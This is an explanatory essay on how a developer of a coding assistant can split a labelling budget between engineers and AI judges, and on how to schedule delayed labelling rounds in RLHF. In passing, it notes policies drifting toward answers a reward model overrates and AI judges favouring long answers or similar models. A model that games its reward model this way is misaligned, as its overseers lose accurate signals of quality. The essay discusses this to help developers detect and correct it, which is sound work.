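After choosing which pairs to label, the developer of the coding assistant must decide whether to pay engineers to label them or use an AI judge. The developer wants to predict the engineers' judgements, but an AI label can cost a hundredth as much as a human one. Comparing equal numbers of human and AI labels is therefore little help in deciding how to spend a fixed budget.

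### What a label costs

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of a human preference pair at $1.30. They derived this from a 2022 project that paid crowdworkers at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 samples. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025), in *Balancing the Budget*, cite lower prices and also give prices for demonstrations, which are example answers for a model to imitate.

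| What the developer buys | From people | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair, Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | 1.0 cent (helpfulness), 1.9 cents (summaries) |
| Preference label, Raghavendra and colleagues | $0.67 | 0.11 cents |
| Demonstration, Raghavendra and colleagues | $0.50–$1.00 | 0.23 cents |

Writing the prompt and both responses makes up only about 1% of the model prices in the first row. Nearly all the rest is for judging, because the AI judge voted 32 times on each pair. With a single vote, a helpfulness pair would cost about 0.05 cents.

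Both prices would be different for code. The judge read about 280 tokens per vote on the helpfulness pairs. If a coding request with its source files ran to 50,000 tokens, reading it for 32 votes would cost about 46 cents at the same rates. An engineer who earns $60 an hour and needs ten minutes per pair would cost $10 per pair.

### A fixed budget spent on one source or the other

Banerjee and colleagues trained three base models, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, to give helpful answers or to summarise Reddit posts. Each model first learned to imitate the preferred responses and then went through DPO on the same pairs. The human data came from public datasets. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the prompts and responses, and Qwen-3-32B chose the preferred ones. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000 for both sources, and human data also had a $13,000 budget. To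 evaluate the trained models, gpt-oss-20b compared their answers to 2,048 test prompts with reference answers.

Most of the gains from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending, after which performance levelled off or fell. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its responses that stopped mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that further examples from one generator and one judge add less and less information.

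Human data showed the opposite pattern. Up to $1,000 of human data from HelpSteer3 barely changed the models' helpfulness. With $13,000 of it, Llama and Qwen exceeded their best results with synthetic data, but Olmo did not. On summarisation, human data still gave worse results than synthetic data for all three models, even at $13,000. Llama reached a win rate of 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data.

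Qwen could already summarise before any of this training, and a small amount of human data made it much worse.

| Human pairs | Cost | Qwen's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0.41 |
| 76 | $100 | 0.33 |
| 230 | $300 | 0.20 |
| 769 | $1,000 | 0.28 |
| 3,000 | $3,900 | 0.31 |
| 6,000 | $7,800 | 0.42 |
| 12,000 | $15,600 | 0.53 |

Undoing the damage took about 6,000 pairs. Banerjee and colleagues think a small dataset can degrade an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. They don't report results after the imitation stage alone, so the harm could have come from imitating a few hundred old summaries, from DPO, or from both. The coding assistant also starts with skills that training could degrade, so its developer should compare it with the untrained version after training on a small first batch.

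Mixing the sources didn't help either. Banerjee and colleagues spent between 95% and 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that even at the 95% split, the budget covered about 64,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs and only 9,500 human ones. Llama's win rate on summarisation was 52% to 56% at every split, below its result with either source alone. On helpfulness, single runs of Qwen slightly exceeded its best human-data result at two of the splits, but the average of two runs never did.

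### Whether the labels made the difference

On helpfulness, the two sources were similar pair for pair, and human data lost at equal cost mainly because it was expensive. About 9,800 synthetic pairs cost $100, while 10,000 human pairs cost $13,000. Those 10,000 human pairs were enough for two of the models to pass their synthetic peak. On summarisation, price can't be the whole explanation, because most of the synthetic gain came within the first $100, or about 5,000 pairs, while 10,000 human pairs fell short.

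One likely reason is the age of the human pairs. Stiennon and colleagues collected the summaries in 2020, from much weaker models than the one that wrote the synthetic responses. A policy that imitates the preferred responses in old comparisons learns to write like an old model, whether people or an AI chose those responses. HelpSteer3, the most recent human source, also did better on helpfulness than Anthropic's 2022 dataset, even though the test prompts came from Anthropic's dataset. The experiment changed the prompts, responses and labels together, so it compares whole datasets rather than human and AI judgement. Comparing judgement alone would require people and a model to label the same new pairs.

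The summarisation test may also have favoured the synthetic data. The instructions for the labelling judge and the evaluating judge share much of their wording, including the same three criteria of coverage, accuracy and coherence, while the human raters in 2020 had different instructions. Models trained on the synthetic labels therefore learned something close to the rubric later used to grade them.

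Banerjee and colleagues checked the evaluator against two of the paper's authors, who each labelled 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the evaluator agreed with one of them 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the two people agreed only 60% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. With so few comparisons, each figure is uncertain by about 12 points either way. These results are no evidence that the evaluator is worse than a person, but they can't show that users would notice the difference between a 59% and a 72% win rate.

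The price estimate matters less, since Banerjee and colleagues varied it from $1.00 to $1.60 and the overall pattern didn't change. Even at Raghavendra and colleagues' price of $0.67 per pair, the 10,000 human pairs would cost $6,700. Synthetic data had already produced most of its gains at $400, and a human pair would have to cost 4 cents to match that total.

Human involvement doesn't guarantee useful labels, though. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset infers preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and every model trained on it was less helpful than its untrained baseline. Readers upvote jokes and early comments as well as helpful ones. Filtering by subject and by score didn't fix the problem.

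### Demonstrations before preferences

A budget for human feedback can also pay for demonstrations. Raghavendra and colleagues tested different splits between demonstrations and preference pairs, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Their more than 1,000 training runs covered four tasks and several base models of up to 8 billion parameters. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, the best results came from using more preference pairs, often three for each demonstration. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them demonstrations did as well as 20,000 with three quarters demonstrations.

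In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, every human budget up to $1,000 bought fewer than 800 pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues found preference data of little use in that range, so the poor results there aren't surprising.

Spending nothing on demonstrations was also a mistake, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered with a single word or phrase, and even 10,000 preference pairs didn't reliably teach it to show its working in the required format. Moving less than a tenth of the budget to demonstrations raised performance on tests such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

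This is a coverage problem. If the reference policy writes a worked solution once in a million answers, a reward advantage of 1 at $\beta=0.1$ raises its share to only about 2%. After training on a few demonstrations, the reference policy writes worked solutions often enough for preference training to be effective. Lowering $\beta$ also helped slightly.

The split between demonstrations and preference labels also depends on their relative prices. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that a human demonstration costs one to two times as much as a human preference label. They simulated demonstrations costing from a fifth to ten times as much as a preference label, and at most of these ratios it was better to buy mainly preference labels after some initial demonstrations. The coding assistant has probably had enough demonstrations for chat already, but may need some for a new kind of output, such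 as patches in a format it has rarely written.

### Sending each pair to a person or a model

Instead of choosing one source for the whole dataset, a developer can send people only the pairs that a model is likely to get wrong. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do this in five steps:

1. Have a language model label every pair.
2. Train a reward model on those labels and calculate, for each pair, the labelled winner's reward minus the loser's.
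3. Keep the AI label where the difference is large and positive.
4. Reverse the label where the difference is strongly negative. From there, have people label pairs in order of increasing difference.
5. Retrain the reward model on the human labels and the trusted AI labels, and repeat.

A reward model should learn the judge's main habits and, when a label doesn't fit them, score the chosen response below the rejected one. For example, if the reward model has learned to score patches higher when they pass the test, but the judge chose a failing patch, the chosen score minus the rejected score is negative and the label is suspect. On two public datasets, Xu and colleagues report matching the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels. At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $9,000 to $10,000 instead of $130,000.

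This works for isolated mistakes, but not for a consistent bias. If the judge always prefers patches with long explanations, the reward model learns to prefer them too. The difference is then large and positive on the pairs where engineers would disagree with the judge, so the method keeps those labels. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from this trusted group, but the sample contains less than 0.1% of the data and is intended to catch only major misalignment. A developer could make it larger. As in the selection experiments, the human labels already existed, so the saving in raters' time is untested.

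### When AI labels share the policy's errors

The danger is greatest when the policy labels its own outputs. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, treating a model's most common answer to each problem as correct. Performance rose at first and then collapsed. Training made common wrong answers more common, so the labels became less accurate and reinforced the same answers in the next round. When the researchers excluded the wrong labels, performance stayed stable, which suggests that those labels were the main cause of the collapse.

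Suppose the policy answers a problem eight times, giving the same wrong answer five times and the right answer three times. The majority vote rewards the five wrong answers and penalises the three right ones. A true label reverses all eight signals. If all eight answers are wrong, the true label only removes the misleading signal, because there is no correct answer to reward. By Wang and colleagues' measure, this correction is half as large as the first.

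They trained a classifier to predict which labels were wrong and which corrections would be largest, then used it to choose 20% of the problems and bought true labels for those. Training on the corrected labels did better than training on majority votes alone and closed much of the gap to training with all the true labels. In a preliminary comparison, training still collapsed when the labels to correct were chosen in other ways, including at random.

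Mathematics has checkable answers, so these results don't carry over directly to preferences. A separate AI judge also makes some different mistakes from the policy. But *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that AI judges favour longer answers and answers from models similar to themselves. If the assistant writes a patch that calls a function since removed from a library, a judge trained on the same old documentation may approve it. Running the code would expose that error without a human label. Neither a test run nor a similar judge would show that engineers find the patch hard to maintain.

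### Correcting AI labels to measure quality

A developer who wants to know how often users would prefer a new model needs an accurate average more than accurate individual labels. This makes a biased judge much easier to use. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference, a 2023 method for the kind of correction used earlier, which adjusts an estimate from many AI labels using a small human sample.

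Let $Y$ be 1 if a person prefers the new model's response and 0 otherwise, and let $f$ be the AI judge's label for the same pair. The judge labels $N$ pairs, and both the judge and people label a separate random sample of $n$ pairs. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N}.$$

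The first sum is the judge's average and the second corrects its bias. If the judge gives the new model a win rate of 76% and overstates the win rate by 6 points on the shared sample, the estimate is 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that this estimate is unbiased for any sample sizes. For yes-or-no labels, $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)$ is the share of pairs on which the judge's label differs from the human label, minus the square of the bias.

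Suppose the true win rate is 70%, so human labels have a variance of $0.7\times0.3=0.21$. An unbiased judge disagrees with people on 12% of pairs, and the developer has $n=1{,}000$ and $N=100{,}000$. The variance is then

$$\frac{0.12}{1{,}000}+\frac{0.21}{100{,}000}=0.000122,$$

which is what about 1,720 human labels would give on their own. The 95% margin of error shrinks from 2.8 points to 2.2. However many AI labels the developer adds, the equivalent can't exceed $0.21/0.12$ times the human sample, or 1,750 labels.

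At Banerjee and colleagues' prices, this example saves no money. The AI labels cost about $1,030 and the 1,000 human labels cost $1,300, for a total of $2,330, while the equivalent 1,720 human labels would cost $2,236. The cheapest combination has about 15 AI-only pairs for each human-labelled pair. With 1,000 human-labelled pairs and 15,000 AI-only pairs, the estimate is as precise as one from 1,570 human labels and costs 28% less.

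A 12% disagreement rate is also optimistic for open-ended chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.3% of about 55,000 human votes from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots. If the votes split evenly and the judge is unbiased, $\mathrm{Var}(Y-f)$ is 0.317, which is larger than the 0.25 variance of the human votes, so using the AI labels makes the estimate less precise than ignoring them.

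A 2024 refinement called power tuning prevents this by multiplying $f$ by a weight $\lambda$ in both sums. The best weight falls towards zero as the judge becomes less informative. With the same sample sizes as before, 1,000 human labels are worth the following:

| AI judge | Without tuning | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees on 12% of pairs | 1,720 | 2,020 |
| Disagrees on 32% of pairs | 780 | 1,150 |

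The correction is valid only for the kind of responses it was estimated on. If the judge overrates headings and the next version of the policy writes more of them, the old correction will be too small. After each substantial change in the policy, the developer therefore needs either human labels on a new random sample of responses or density ratios to reweight the old sample, which are problematic on long text.

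### Fewer expert labels for the same precision

Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, choose which items experts should label so that the final estimate is as precise as possible. They worked with a nonprofit that helps homeless people and has about 40,000 written case notes. They wanted to estimate how more frequent outreach would affect clients' housing.

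The method starts with a small labelled batch, which shows where the AI labels are unreliable and how much each item affects the final estimate. It then gives the more useful items a higher chance of going to an expert, and uses these known chances to weight the labels correctly. Chae and colleagues matched the precision of random selection with 26–31% fewer expert labels for housing placement, and with 25–28% fewer for progress towards a housing application. On LMArena votes, the reduction was 37–48%.

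A simple example shows where such savings come from. Suppose an unbiased judge disagrees with engineers on 5% of easy pairs, which make up 80% of traffic, and on 40% of hard pairs. Overall disagreement is 12%, as before. Labelling each group at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of the judge's errors in that group would send 41% of the human labels to hard pairs, and the correction would need 22% fewer labels for the same precision.

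These savings came at budgets of roughly 30–60% of full annotation, far more than a developer with 100,000 pairs could afford. The case notes also record facts about clients rather than preferences between responses, so the LMArena result is more relevant here.

### Correcting AI labels during training

The same correction can go inside a training loss. Xia and colleagues calculate the DPO loss on the AI labels, then use the pairs that people have also labelled to estimate how far the AI labels distort it:

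$$L=L_{\mathrm{AI}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\big[\ell_i(\text{AI label})-\ell_i(\text{human label})\big].$$

The bracket is zero when the human and AI labels agree. Otherwise, it shifts the loss towards the human label to account for similar pairs that nobody checked. The weight $w_i$ is the density ratio for the pair, which corrects for the difference if the human-labelled responses came from another model.

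Banerjee and colleagues treated every label alike, so their mixtures had no such correction. Xia and colleagues warn that adding a few human labels to many AI labels doesn't generally remove the AI labels' bias. In their test on film reviews, they reversed 40% of the labels at random and then restored the correct label for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary DPO on the mixture won 83.9% of comparisons with the starting model, DPO with the correction won 93.3%, and DPO on entirely correct labels won 96.1%.

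However, random reversals are easier to handle than a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, because they average out. The theory covers consistent bias, but this experiment doesn't test it. The "human" labels in the experiment also came from GPT-4o mini. Nobody has yet compared the method with purely synthetic data at equal cost.

### Where a small human budget does most

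These studies support spending the first human labels on auditing the AI judge. If the judge overrates the new model by 6 points and disagrees with engineers on 12% of pairs, about 200 labels give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. That costs $260 at crowdworkers' prices, or $2,000 at $10 a pair. If the labels are drawn at random, they can also be used to correct the judge's estimate of quality.

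If the audit finds a problem, the next step is to calibrate the judge. In the case notes that Chae and colleagues studied, experts found that 4.6% of notes recorded a milestone, such as a completed step towards housing. An off-the-shelf Gemma 3 model put the figure at only about 1%. After the model was trained on expert labels, its estimate matched the experts' on held-out notes. The developer has to keep some expert labels out of training to test the judge, because it will look more accurate than it is on examples it has learned from.

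The case for buying human labels to train the policy directly is weakest at small budgets. Banerjee and colleagues needed thousands of pairs before human data caught up with AI data, and at $10 a pair, the 10,000 pairs they used would cost the developer $100,000. The case is stronger for pairs where the audit shows that the judge and engineers consistently disagree, since more AI labels there would only teach the assistant the judge's mistake.

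## Scheduling labelling rounds when labels arrive late

Human labels take time as well as money. While engineers judge a batch of the coding assistant's patches, the developer can either keep training on old information or wait. The better choice depends on how long the labels take and what changes in the meantime.

### Delays of minutes, weeks and months

Some labels arrive minutes late during training. A test suite may take several minutes to run, and an engineer may take longer to review a queue of patches. Meanwhile the policy goes through a few more updates, so it would now write the same patch with a slightly different probability, but the prompt, the code and the engineer's standards are still the same.

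A contracted labelling round takes weeks. If training continues during that time, the policy may start producing kinds of answers that aren't in the batch being labelled. Pausing training keeps the labels on-policy but leaves the hardware idle.

Other outcomes, such as whether a patch is still in place or has caused a bug, appear only after months of use. By then the developer has probably replaced the model, the source files have changed, and engineers may ask for different things and judge them differently. A label that records what happened to the old patch may therefore not predict what would happen to a new one.

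### How delay affects a learner's losses

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied a learner that makes a series of decisions and gets feedback on each some steps later. They measured regret, the reward the learner loses compared with always following the best fixed strategy. The effect of delay depends on whether the problem is stochastic, where each action's outcomes are independent draws from a fixed distribution, or adversarial, where outcomes can follow any sequence, including one chosen to mislead the learner.

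For adversarial problems, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of an ordinary algorithm. Each copy makes a decision and waits for the feedback before making another. If feedback always takes $\tau$ steps, this requires $\tau+1$ copies, and each handles only a fraction of the decisions. If one copy's regret after $n$ decisions is at most $f(n)$, the total is at most

$$(\tau+1)\,f\!\left(\frac{n}{\tau+1}\right).$$

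A typical $f(n)$ is $\sqrt n$, so a delay of $\tau$ steps multiplies the bound by $\sqrt{\tau+1}$. Over 10,000 decisions, a delay of 100 steps raises the bound from 100 to about 1,005.

In a stochastic problem, a result is equally informative whenever it arrives. The learner can store late results by action and use one the next time the ordinary algorithm asks for that action. Delay then only adds to the regret:

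$$\mathbb{E}[R_n]\le\mathbb{E}[R_n^{\text{no delay}}]+\sum_i\Delta_i\,\mathbb{E}[G_i^*],$$

where $\Delta_i$ is how much worse action $i$ is than the best one, and $G_i^*$ is the largest number of results for it that are pending at once. For two actions that differ by 0.1, a standard algorithm's regret bound over 10,000 decisions is about 737. Up to 100 pending results add at most 10.

These are upper bounds. Joulani and colleagues had matching lower bounds only for learners that also see the outcomes of actions they didn't take.

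Both bounds depend on how many results are pending, and a review queue has limited room for them. *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays* (2025) studies learners that can track only a limited number of pending results, and so must balance waiting for slow feedback against keeping that number down.

### A few well-timed batches

Clinical trials face a similar problem because doctors treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analyses a trial of two treatments. In each batch, equal numbers of patients get each treatment until one is clearly better, and everyone after that gets the better one. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, everyone in it gets the treatment with the higher average result so far.

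With $T$ patients and $M$ batches, the worst-case regret grows roughly as $T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$. The table shows this rate for 10,000 patients, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 464 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 193 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 136 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 116 |
| Update after every patient | 1/2 | 100 |

On the same rough scale, the three-batch schedule has checks after about 190 patients and about 2,700 patients. The small first batch limits how many people get the worse treatment before the first check. With five equal batches, 1,000 patients would get it before anyone looked at the results.

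In simulations with normally distributed outcomes and 10,000 to 40,000 patients, five well-timed batches beat a standard algorithm that used about 50. The standard algorithm usually had lower regret in other settings, but it needed many more batches. For a trial that measures outcomes six months after treatment, Perchet and colleagues estimate that their schedule would take a year and a half and the standard algorithm up to 28 years.

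*Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to any number of options. It also proved that choosing the batch times as results arrive is essentially no better than the best fixed schedule.

Learning in a few batches works less well when one option is clearly better. In that case, a continuously updating learner's regret grows only like $\log T$. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives an upper bound for $B$ batches that is larger by a factor of $T^{1/B}$. For 10,000 trials, that factor is 100 with two batches and about 6 with five. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) proves that when rewards are linear in known features, no algorithm with one or two batches can reach the lowest possible long-run regret.

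### Assumptions that RLHF breaks

An assistant rarely writes the same patch twice, whereas a trial repeats each treatment many times, so a late label is useful only if the reward model generalises from it. Training against a reward model also moves the policy towards answers that the model scores too highly, whereas giving a treatment doesn't change how well it works. The loss from waiting for labels can therefore grow with every update, which makes the additive bound too optimistic. The adversarial bound doesn't fit either, because it compares the learner with a fixed strategy and doesn't describe a policy that learns to exploit an old reward model.

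Joulani and colleagues also assume that delays are independent of outcomes. Suppose engineers accept 1,000 patches and revert 200 of them at a steady rate over the next 30 days. The developer counts a patch as a success if it is still in place on day 30. By day 15 the developer has recorded 100 failures and no successes, so a reward model trained on those labels would predict that every patch fails. The developer should wait until a whole group of patches is 30 days old before using any of its labels.

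Finally, regret includes losses during learning, so the best schedules for clinical trials start with a small batch. Raters can compare bad patches without harming users, so the developer cares mainly about the final policy. Kim and colleagues' proofs imply that the first batch must then be large enough to improve the policy reliably. A schedule copied from clinical trials could make that batch too small.

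### Correcting a fast score when the late label arrives

Asynchronous RLHF reduces idle time by having some machines generate responses while others update the policy, so a response may come from a policy several steps old. Raj (2026) notes in *Retroactive Advantage Correction* that such systems limit how far these older policies can drift from the current one. This controls the age of the responses, but a label can still arrive after the update it was meant for.

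Raj's method uses a fast score at once and corrects it later. Suppose a reward model gives a patch 0.8, and the policy trains on that score. Five updates later, the test suite gives the patch 0.2. The method adds a correction to the next update's advantage, the number that determines how strongly training raises or lowers a response's probability:

$$\delta=w(\Delta)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(y\mid x)}\right)\big(r_{\text{slow}}-r_{\text{fast}}\big).$$

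The delay $\Delta$ is measured in updates, and $w(\Delta)=e^{-\Delta/1000}$ slightly reduces the weight of older labels. If the policy is now half as likely to write the patch, the correction is about $0.5\times(-0.6)$, or −0.3. If the patch has become more likely, the cap limits the correction to about −0.6.

Raj proves that the corrections add up to the full difference between slow and fast scores if every late label eventually counts at full weight, the capped ratio averages 1, and the ratio is independent of the fast score's error. If 15% of the weight never counts, the total correction is 15% too small. The ratio's average also falls as the policy moves. In the Git example, the capped ratio would average only 0.45 for a policy that moved from the dataset's distribution to the current one. The method is therefore better suited to delays of minutes than of weeks.

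The main experiment used a toy decision problem with three states and two actions, whose best policy was known. One score was fast but noisy, and two accurate scores arrived late. Compared with using the fast score alone, the correction brought the learned policy 47.9 times closer to the best one. Waiting for the late scores brought it 27.1 times closer but took 26 times as long as training on the fast score. The 95% intervals, 21 to 151 for the correction and 20 to 99 for waiting, overlap heavily, so correcting late has a clear advantage in speed, but the experiment doesn't show that it is more accurate than waiting.

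The figure of 47.9 also depends on details that shouldn't matter much. It fell to 27.1 when Raj removed the age weight, even though, under the theorem, giving every label full weight removes the bias. The average over five versions of the three-state problem was 17.9, and with 20 states and eight actions it was 4.65.

Raj has not yet tested the method by training a language model. A smaller check used 500 responses from a fixed 8-billion-parameter model, with an untrained scoring layer as the fast score and a public reward model as the slow one. When every label was five steps late, the correction reduced the error in the advantages by a factor of 1.38. When delays varied, the factors were 0.96 and 1.02, so the error hardly changed. The check also added each correction to whichever response was current when the label arrived. In real training, that could reward or penalise the wrong patch,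 so a developer would have to apply each correction to the response it belongs to.

### When checking takes too long

For some tasks, even an automatic check is slow. Rozanov, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *The FIL Hypothesis*, call the time from an answer to its verification the Feedback Information Loop (FIL). They argue that long loops will limit methods that learn only from large amounts of data. If each check takes $\tau$ hours and $k$ checks can run at once, a project of $B$ hours has room for

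$$M=\frac{kB}{\tau}$$

checks. A million one-hour checks, run one after another, would take 114 years. They chose a million because systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned the game of Go by playing itself, used several million examples.

Preference training has needed far fewer labels. Raters work in parallel, so with enough of them a two-week round can return 10,000 labels as easily as 1,000. But the developer still has to wait for the labels from one round to learn from them before starting the next, so the delay limits the number of rounds more than the number of labels.

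The cap is much tighter when checks need scarce equipment. If testing a patch takes a week on the only suitable machine, the developer can test only eight in eight weeks. If 1% of patches are good enough, there is an 8% chance that at least one of the eight will pass. If quick checks for compilation and basic errors raise that share to 10% among the patches tested, the chance rises to 57%.

Rozanov and colleagues recommend staged checks of this kind, based on how human experts work. In what they call an initial validation, they report better results than existing methods on writing programs for graphics processors, where a check takes about 2 to 30 minutes. They used an already trained model to search for solutions, so their results don't show what happens when training depends on human judgements that take weeks.

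### An eight-week plan

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant can buy 12,000 labels over eight weeks. Each labelling round takes two weeks and each training run takes one. The developer reserves 2,000 labels to detect problems:

- 960 for an anchor set of 240 pairs, with two raters labelling each pair on two occasions;
- 1,040 for two checks of 520 fresh pairs each, just enough to detect a five-point fall in the reward model's agreement with people.

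The other 10,000 labels can go into one round or two.

| Weeks | One round of 10,000 | Two rounds of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Label; first anchor-set labels | Label; first anchor-set labels |
| 3 | Train | Train |
| 4–5 | First check; relabel anchor set | Label the new policy's responses; first check; relabel anchor set |
| 6 | Spare | Train again |
| 7–8 | Second check | Second check |

A third round would take the project to nine weeks even without a final check.

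To compare the plans, let $b$ be the batch size needed to reliably halve the policy's distance from the best policy it could reach. If the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels, a batch of $n$ labels leaves a fraction $\tfrac12\sqrt{b/n}$ of that distance. We also assume that halving the remaining distance in round 2 takes no more labels than halving the original distance in round 1.

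If $b$ is 4,000, one round of 10,000 labels leaves 32% of the distance. Splitting the labels into two rounds of 5,000 leaves 45% after the first round and 20% after the second, so two rounds are better.

If $b$ is 7,000, one round leaves 42% of the distance, but a batch of 5,000 is below the threshold and may not improve the policy at all. If both batches of 5,000 fail, the whole distance remains. If they still help in proportion to their size, each leaves 59% of what remained before it and the two together leave 35%, so two rounds are still better. If each batch instead either helps by that much or does nothing, independently of the other, two rounds are better on average only if a batch helps at least 87% of the time.

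The developer can limit the risk by pooling the labels from both rounds. In the algorithm that Kim and colleagues analysed, each round trains only on its new batch, so a failed first batch is wasted. If the developer keeps that batch, they have 10,000 labels after the second round, much as in the one-round plan but three weeks later. In round 2, pairing each new response with one from the original policy would also show directly whether round 1 had helped.

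An uneven split may be better still. If $b$ is 7,000, the developer could label 7,000 pairs in the first round and 3,000 in the second. Under the crude coverage formula used earlier, $C(r)=e^{2r}$, with a starting distance of 3, the second halving would take only about 1,400 labels, so the second round would leave 17% of the starting distance. The real saving depends on how quickly coverage improves, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

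### Estimating the threshold with a pilot

The developer can't observe the distance to the best policy, but can measure how often a trained policy's answers beat those of the starting policy. The threshold then becomes the smallest batch that nearly always achieves a chosen win rate, such as 55%. A pilot could estimate it with AI labels before the human round begins:

1. Have an AI judge label a large pool of pairs from the current policy.
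2. Draw separate batches of several sizes, such as 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 7,500.
3. Train a copy of the starting policy on each batch.
4. Compare each copy with the starting policy on new prompts, and count how many reach the chosen win rate.

Each size needs many runs. Ten successes out of ten show only that the success rate is above 74%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is above 87% takes 21 successes in a row. A full training run takes a week, so the developer would have to use a smaller model or much shorter runs. The threshold for the full assistant could then be different.

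AI labels may also be more consistent than engineers' labels, which would make the estimate too low. The developer can reverse some of the AI labels at random to imitate human disagreement. Reversing 20% of labels shrinks the average signal to 60% of its size, so the same precision takes about 2.8 times as many labels ($1/0.6^2$). A threshold of 1,800 with clean labels would become about 5,000.

The developer can use the first human labels to test the estimate. If the vendor delivers weekly, the developer could train on the first 2,500 labels and compare the result with the AI-labelled runs of that size. If the human labels produce a much smaller gain, the developer can put more of the 10,000 labels into the first round, provided the contract allows it.

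### When to stop training or start a round early

Pausing loses little progress if the developer saves the policy at regular intervals and can resume later, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. During the training week, the developer should pause if separately trained reward models begin to differ more in how they score the policy's answers, or if an AI judge starts to rate an earlier version higher while the reward-model score is still rising. The developer should also set a KL limit in advance, because a reward model trained on a given number of comparisons is reliable only up to a limited divergence.

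A new labelling round takes thousands of labels and two weeks, so the developer needs stronger evidence before starting one. If people prefer the earlier version on a random sample of prompts, or the reward model's agreement with them has fallen by five points on fresh pairs, the developer should stop training against that reward model and label responses from the last good version. In the two-round plan, a warning early in week 3 could justify sending out the second batch immediately instead of finishing the week's training, so the developer should reserve that option in the contract.

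Other findings call for different labels. A rise in coding requests justifies an early round only if a small labelled sample shows that the reward model does worse on them. If judgements on the anchor set have changed, the developer should first find out whether the raters or their opinions changed, and may need to relabel old pairs before buying new ones. If the first check shows that the reward model predicts people's choices as well as before, the developer could save the second 5,000 labels for the next version.

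Outcomes that take a month arrive too late to guide training in this plan. If the developer releases a policy after week 3, its first patches are 30 days old in week 8. The developer can then test whether engineers kept the patches they first preferred.
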